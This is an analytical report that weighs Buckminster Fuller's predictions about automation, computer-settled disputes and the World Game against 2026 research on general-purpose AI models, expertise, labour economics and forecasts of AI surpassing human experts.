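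Some inventions are easily worth $2 billion a year, and either of the examples in Carrier's version, an improved transistor or a better strain of rice, could qualify. But trained specialists with laboratories or experimental fields made the first transistors and bred the high-yielding rice of the 1960s. The fellowship should be credited only with breakthroughs that would not have happened without it, and nobody knows how many of those would come from people with an income but no equipment, colleagues or training.

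Fuller's underlying belief that society wastes talent has better support. In *Who Becomes an Inventor in America?* (2019), Alex Bell and colleagues found that children from the richest 1 per cent of families were ten times as likely to become inventors as children from families below the median income. Differences in early maths scores explained less than a third of the gap. Growing up around inventors made a large difference, which suggests that the best time to help is childhood, long before anyone loses a job. This evidence supports Fuller's plans for education more than his fellowship.

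Fuller wrote that these steps would come "within the next decade" and added, "There is no doubt about it." He had already told the Edwardsville planners in 1961 that the problem of earning a living would disappear for good in the next decade. Neither forecast came true. The nearest thing was a minimum income for poor families with children, which President Richard Nixon proposed in August 1969. The plan required adults who could work to register for work or training, and it failed in the Senate. Fuller also expected office towers to empty and become homes, with computers doing the paperwork in a few basements. Instead, the number of employed Americans rose from about 78 million in 1969 to 99 million in 1979.

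### Who would command the machines

If most people were to study, fish and think, someone still had to decide what the automated economy should produce. Fuller called the arrangement "comprehensively commanded automation", which suggests that a person with a broad view would give the orders. But he never said who that person was, and Fearnley doubts that he ever used the phrase again. The *Operating Manual* gives the role to computers in some passages and to designers in others.

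Fuller thought that rival governments, scientists and religious leaders could never give way to one another without humiliation, but that all could accept the "utterly impersonal problem solutions of the computers". At the end of the book he wrote that the deadlock between hostile states "will be resolved by the computer". His evidence was that airline passengers sit calmly while a computer helps to land the plane in fog.

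The passengers are calm because they all want to reach the same runway, but hostile states want different outcomes. For example, two countries that share a river might have two plans for its water. The first would feed 10 million people upstream and 4 million downstream, and the second would feed 6 million in each country. A computer told to feed as many people as possible would select the first plan, and one told to do the best for the worse-off country would select the second. The calculation is impersonal, but someone has to choose the instruction, and the two countries would fight over that choice.

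Fuller's hope that computers could settle disputes between governments also conflicts with his own account of computers. He had called the computer a superspecialist and said that only people can integrate and foresee. Weighing every government's aims to find a settlement would require the very abilities he reserved for people. If computers can do this, people have no reserved role; otherwise, people must settle the disputes, and Fuller still needs the politicians he hoped to replace.

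He could escape the dilemma by claiming only that people would draw up the plans, computers would work out the consequences, and leaders would accept an unwelcome result more easily from a machine than from a rival. This happened in the late 1970s, when negotiators at the United Nations conference on the law of the sea could not agree on what mining companies should pay for minerals from the deep seabed. A computer model built at MIT showed delegates how various fees would affect a mine's profits. In *The Computer as Mediator* (1981), James Sebenius, who was on the American delegation, credited the model with helping them reach terms. But in 1982 the United States refused to sign the finished treaty, largely because of its rules on seabed mining.

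### The World Game

The World Game was Fuller's attempt to put such planning into practice. He proposed it in the 1960s as a peaceful counterpart to military war games. Players had to find ways to "make the world work" for everyone, without harming the environment or putting anyone at a disadvantage. *Buckminster Fuller as Captain of Spaceship Earth*, by the historian Peder Anker (2007), describes a $22 million centre that Fuller proposed for the game in 1969 at Southern Illinois University, with a dome 400 feet across covered in computer-controlled lights. The university ended up with a smaller centre that resembled a planetarium and had the continents painted on its dome.

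Players elsewhere had only maps on a wall. According to Anker, Fuller lectured for a day or so and left for the next campus. The players then split into groups, each of which traced the history of a resource such as oil and projected its future under different inventions. Some weeks later they combined their results on the maps and looked for problems that might solve each other. In one case they paired unemployment with the energy shortage, since people without jobs could invent ways to save energy.

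The first seminar, in New York in 1969, had 26 participants. In 1970, a second group of 34 at Southern Illinois University tried to move the game onto a computer, but the university's machine was slow and soon ran out of memory. On paper, their flowcharts became unreadable after a few variables, and players lost sight of the whole. A computer could help with that, but the group first had to decide how much detail to include, such as whether to represent a diet as calories and protein or as actual meals.

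### Captains and designers

In Anker's reading, Fuller took his model of leadership from the Navy, added the technocratic belief that experts should manage society, and put designers in command of Spaceship Earth. Fuller told architecture students that politics would be obsolete by 2000, and he urged opponents of the Vietnam War to take up design instead of "mere political agitation". Anker concludes that this threatened to displace all political activity, including the civil rights and anti-war movements.

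Some details of Anker's criticism are unfair. He writes that Fuller's computer would replace specialists because it "would contain complete knowledge", whereas the *Operating Manual* says it would do so through speed and stamina. He also puts too much weight on the book's closing call for "planners, architects, and engineers" to take the initiative, which is a natural way to end an address to planners. But his criticism of Fuller's politics holds, because people disagree about what to produce and who should have it, and better design does not settle those disagreements.

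Fred Turner's *Stewart Brand Meets the Cybernetic Counterculture* (2006) examines the person Fuller wanted in charge, whom Fuller called the "Comprehensive Designer" in *Ideas and Integrities* (1963). This designer stays outside industry and government, studies the information they produce and turns their technology to human benefit. Turner finds the ideal less independent than it sounds. The designer's main task is to find patterns in huge amounts of data, so Turner calls him an information processor and traces him to Cold War military research. This is awkward for Fuller, because such a job is an obvious candidate for automation, though Turner does not pursue the point.

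Fuller's best reply to both is that he wanted everyone to become comprehensive. He wrote that coping with the whole planet "is ahead for all of us", and he offered the fellowship to anyone without work. According to the Buckminster Fuller Institute's *World Game*, he chose the word "game" to show that it was open to everyone, "not just the elite few". A free press would publish the players' plans, and public support would force politicians to adopt them. *Buckminster Fuller's World Game and Its Legacy* (Stott, 2022) likewise treats the game as an attempt to turn computer modelling to "more egalitarian ends". Fuller also expected two-way television to let citizens answer yes or no to public questions, in a "constant referendum of democracy".

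This shows he did not want a permanent elite, and publishing the data would be a real safeguard, since the Great Pirates in his story ruled by keeping their knowledge secret. But educating everyone takes at least a generation, and until then the designers would draw up the plans and word the questions. Fuller proposed no way for the public to dismiss them.

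## Fuller's claim and present-day evidence on AI and expertise

Fuller assumed in his plan that computers would do the narrow work and leave people to put the results together. For his claim to hold, the machines must be specialists and the people who use them must become less specialized. Narrow human expertise must also lose its value, or people would have good reason to keep it. Few of the economists and computer scientists who study AI and expertise today mention Fuller, and none designed the research below to test his claim, so the comparison is this report's own.

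### General-purpose machines

For about fifty years after the *Operating Manual*, Fuller's word "superspecialist" described AI fairly well. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could not play draughts. The leading systems of 2026 are large language models, which companies train on enormous amounts of text and other data and sell for almost any purpose. A customer can use the same model to draft a contract and repair a program. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known mathematics prize, acknowledged that such models can now solve major open problems in many areas of mathematics.

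Protein design was recently a job for specialized AI. Many drugs work by binding to one particular protein in the body, and biologists have used models such as RFdiffusion to design small proteins that do this. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published in November 2026, describes general-purpose models doing part of the work by reasoning and writing code. In the first experiment, GPT-6.2 received the three-dimensional structures of five target proteins and proposed shapes intended to bind to them. Of the 322 designs tested in the laboratory, 35 bound, including at least one for every target.

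A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), compares that rate of 10.9 per cent with the 19 per cent in the original RFdiffusion paper. The experiments were separate, so the comparison is only rough. Specialized models also supplied the amino-acid sequences for GPT-6.2's shapes and picked the candidates to test. Fuller expected narrow tools to fill in the details of a broader plan in much this way, but he thought a person would draw up the plan. The specialized models' lead may not last. On a computer benchmark for building proteins around a required feature, an unreleased OpenAI model met both criteria in 43.7 per cent of its designs and RFdiffusion in 27.8 per cent, though nobody had yet tested those designs in a laboratory.

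General models are less reliable at physical work. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, gave several of them control of a simulated humanoid with 29 joints. Each model practised a task five times, then attempted it in ten new scenes, keeping only its notes and code from practice. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts across ten tasks. It succeeded every time at adding a number on an abacus, playing a melody on a toy piano and fitting a part onto a cart. But all the models together got only five dishes into a dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and none got any laundry into the washing machine.

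Another simulated contest had a similar result, according to a second Chinese article, 华尔街见闻's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*. Four general models beat a specialist robot program at following instructions and understanding space, but all four lost to it at skilled handling, such as opening doors and pouring. In one test, a model recognized a cooking pot but held it awkwardly until the testers told it to grip the handles. This nearly reverses Fuller's division of labour, because the machine understood the task as a whole and needed a person's help with the narrow part.

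*HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026) worked around this weakness by giving a general model a set of ready-made skills, such as walking to a place, picking something up and opening a drawer. In a kitchen new to the system, someone asked the robot to fetch some forgotten medicine without saying where it was. The model found the medicine in its stored views of the room, then chose which skills to use and in what order.

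Fuller's premise that only people can integrate is therefore in doubt. He could still argue that people choose the problems, since OpenAI's staff picked the five target proteins and somebody had to want the medicine. That would leave people in charge of purposes, but wanting medicine doesn't require comprehensive training.

Specialized machines may still have a long future. In *Should robots be generalists or specialists?*, Mason (2026) recounts the case he made for them in a debate at a robotics conference. He pictured all the tasks a robot might be given as a space, in which a welding robot covers a small patch and a human-like robot a large one. Building only human-like robots, he argued, would be like wanting every animal to be human. The analogy is loose, because people build robots only for what they can do, whereas animals do not exist to serve us. His kitchen example is better, with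 the cook as the generalist and the dishwasher, rice cooker and blender as specialists. Mason concludes that the right mix depends on the application. His argument supports keeping specialized machines, but it does not show that the generalist must be human, and *HomeBody* gives a language model a role close to the cook's.

### Broader work and broader people

Machines that can integrate knowledge might also help people do it. Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Cybernetic Teammate* at Procter & Gamble, a consumer goods company. Between May and July 2024, 811 employees developed ideas for real products, in areas such as baby care and grooming, during one-day online workshops. The analysis covers 776 of them. Some were technical staff from research and development, and the rest were commercial staff. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in a pair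 with one person from each group, with or without AI.

Compared with proposals by individuals without AI, those by pairs without AI scored 0.24 standard deviations higher, those by individuals with AI 0.37 higher, and those by pairs with AI 0.39 higher. Among people with AI, working with a colleague therefore made little difference to average quality. If the scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.37 puts the average proposal by an individual with AI ahead of about 64% of those by individuals without it.

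The content of the proposals matters more for Fuller's claim. Without AI, technical staff tended to suggest technical solutions and commercial staff commercial ones, but with AI both groups produced balanced proposals. One person with a language model did some of the integrating that the company normally gets by pairing two specialists. The later journal version of *The Cybernetic Teammate*, which covers 791 people, adds that AI mainly improved the ideas people came up with, and that human judgment was still valuable for choosing among them.

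The experiment mainly measured the quality and balance of the proposals and the participants' emotions, so it does not show whether participants' own knowledge broadened, for example whether a chemist understood marketing any better afterwards. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025), by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, gives some reason for doubt, because it suggests that AI can improve people's work while they learn less. The researchers gave chatbots to some of nearly a thousand secondary-school students in Turkey while they practised mathematics. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48 per cent better on the practice problems, but when they later took an exam without it, they did 17 per cent worse than students who had never had one. A version that gave hints instead of answers avoided most of the harm, so much depends on how the tool is built.

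Gruppetta (2026), a former optics researcher who now teaches programming, gives a more encouraging account in *Generalist vs Specialist in the After AI Era*. He writes that AI lets him carry out projects in fields where he knows something but not enough to manage alone. This is one person's experience, and he already had the wide interests that Fuller hoped computers would bring back.

In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (*Nature*, 2026), Qianyue Hao and colleagues used a language model to identify which of 41.3 million natural science papers relied on AI. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who did not, received 4.84 times as many citations and became project leaders 1.37 years earlier. These figures probably overstate AI's effect on careers, because ambitious and well-funded scientists may be quicker to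 adopt it.

Hao and colleagues measured the range of topics by representing each paper as a point in a mathematical space where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They then compared the spread of samples of papers that used AI with that of samples that didn't. AI use was associated with a 4.63 per cent smaller range of topics and 22 per cent less engagement among scientists with one another's work. They attribute this to AI drawing researchers toward subjects that already have plenty of data. The narrowing of topics is small. Much of the AI in these papers was older software built for one kind of data, so general models could have a different effect.

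The two results can be reconciled because one concerns single proposals and the other a whole body of research. Suppose we score proposals from 1 for purely commercial to 7 for purely technical, and a marketer's proposal scores 2 and an engineer's 6 without AI, but both score 4 with it. Each proposal is more balanced, but the company has lost some variety. Similarly, scientists could each work on more subjects while all of them concentrated on the same ones.

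The main objection to Fuller's argument about extinction was that a society of specialists can be adaptable because its members know different things. If AI leads everyone toward the same topics, society could lose that adaptability even as its members become more versatile. Hao and colleagues' finding gives some support to Fuller's fear of narrowness, but it also suggests that computers could add to the problem.

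### What automation does to expertise

Most jobs combine several tasks, and machines rarely take over all of them at once. In *Expertise* (2025), David Autor and Neil Thompson argue that the value of the remaining work depends on which tasks automation removes. If it removes those that need little expertise, the remaining work is harder, fewer people can do it, and pay rises. If it removes the expert tasks, more people qualify and pay falls.

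An office might have four accounting clerks who each work 40 hours a week, spending 30 hours entering and adding figures and 10 hours tracing why the accounts don't match the bank statement. If software took over the entering and adding, 4 × 10 = 40 hours of tracing errors would remain each week, enough for one full-time clerk. That clerk would have to be good at the hardest part of the old job and could ask for higher pay.

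If the software traces the errors instead, the office has 4 × 30 = 120 hours of data entry left, enough for three clerks. Almost anyone who can type accurately could do this work, so wages fall. The number of clerks across the economy may still grow, because employers can choose from many more people and lower wages make it worthwhile to keep more records. Autor and Thompson separate this effect of changing the expertise a job requires from the effect of changing the amount of work.

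They tested the idea on four decades of changes in American occupations, using the language of official job descriptions to judge how much expertise each task required. Wages rose and employment fell where automation had removed inexpert tasks, and the opposite happened where it had removed expert ones. They illustrate both patterns with accounting clerks and inventory clerks. Computers took over routine work in both jobs, but left accounting clerks with the more demanding tasks and inventory clerks with the simpler ones.

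Fuller predicted neither outcome. The accounting clerk who keeps the job becomes more specialized, because tracing errors now fills the whole week. The data-entry clerk needs less expertise but gains no breadth. For Fuller's outcome, software would have to take over both tasks and leave the clerk with broader work, such as advising the owner on whether the business can afford a second shop. This could happen, and some accountants already do such work. But nothing in Autor and Thompson's account implies that this is the usual result, and a general-purpose model might also give that advice.

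### Forecasts of AI that beats the experts

Autor and Thompson's evidence comes from a period in which every occupation they studied still needed people for some tasks. Some forecasters expect that to change very soon. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They also think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow AI development. The term roughly means AI so capable that a company would rather keep its automated researchers and dismiss all the human ones than employ the best human researchers without any AI.

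The biggest reason for the forecast was an estimate by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even in their most aggressive model, the chance of such a speed-up by November 2026 had been less than 4 per cent. This surprise is a reason to take rapid progress seriously, but it also shows how far off the model was. METR's range for the overall speed-up was 1.3 to 3 times, and the forecasters warned that their modelling might contain errors, though they thought these were very unlikely to change the main conclusions.

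Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, expects a slower and less complete change. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July talk to AI researchers, Narayanan (2026) argued that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. He compares AI to technologies such as electricity, whose economic effects depended on more than the original invention. He still expects jobs to change radically, and he advises people to build skills that complement AI, along with "agency and taste and judgment". If AI turns out to amplify people, he argues, anyone who gave up on skills to make money quickly will have wasted the best time in history to build them. However, someone could also spend years on a skill that AI then replaces.

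The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Lifland and colleagues forecast what AI will be able to do, while Narayanan is mostly concerned with what happens to work afterwards, and a machine may be able to do a job for years before employers use it for that job. He also allows that AI improving itself, which the forecasters expect, could break the pattern of earlier technologies.

The difference matters a great deal for Fuller, though. Narayanan's future still has a role for his comprehensivist, because taste and judgment are close to what Fuller thought people would contribute. If the forecast is right, AI will overtake specialists much as Fuller predicted, but it will also be better than people at integrating. Lifland and colleagues even include "research taste" among the abilities they use to project progress. People might still find paid work through comparative advantage,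 but broad thinking would be no safer from automation than other work. Fuller could still recommend it, since he wanted to pay people to think whether or not anything came of it.

### Understanding as the aim

The Fields medallists give a reason for human thought that holds even when AI can solve the problem. Tao and the other signatories describe solving problems as "only a tool and proxy" for insight. A famous problem used to be a good test of insight, because nobody could solve it without finding ideas that other mathematicians would then study, simplify and eventually teach. When AI produces the solution, people can have the answer without that process. The medallists argue that AI's ideas will "never become fully alive" unless mathematicians are willing to develop them and connect them with the rest of the subject.

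As a prediction about machines, this is doubtful, because a model that can prove a hard theorem may also learn to explain it and relate it to other work. It is stronger as a statement of purpose. If the aim is for people to understand mathematics, a machine can help them but cannot understand it for them. Fuller similarly distinguished storing facts from grasping principles, but he added that only people could grasp principles. The medallists' argument would hold even if machines could grasp them too.

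Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied that the objections "will not age well". In *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), he points out that standards of understanding have changed before. The proof that classifies the finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of symmetry, is thousands of pages long, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. He expects whole communities of mathematicians to interpret what AI produces, and sees no great harm in that. If he is right, people will still understand mathematics collectively, but each person will understand only part of it, whereas Fuller wanted individuals to see the whole.

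The medallists' views also only partly support Fuller's claim. They value hard problems partly because working on them trains students, and they credit years of training, which in mathematics is mostly specialized, with developing people's ability to ask new questions.
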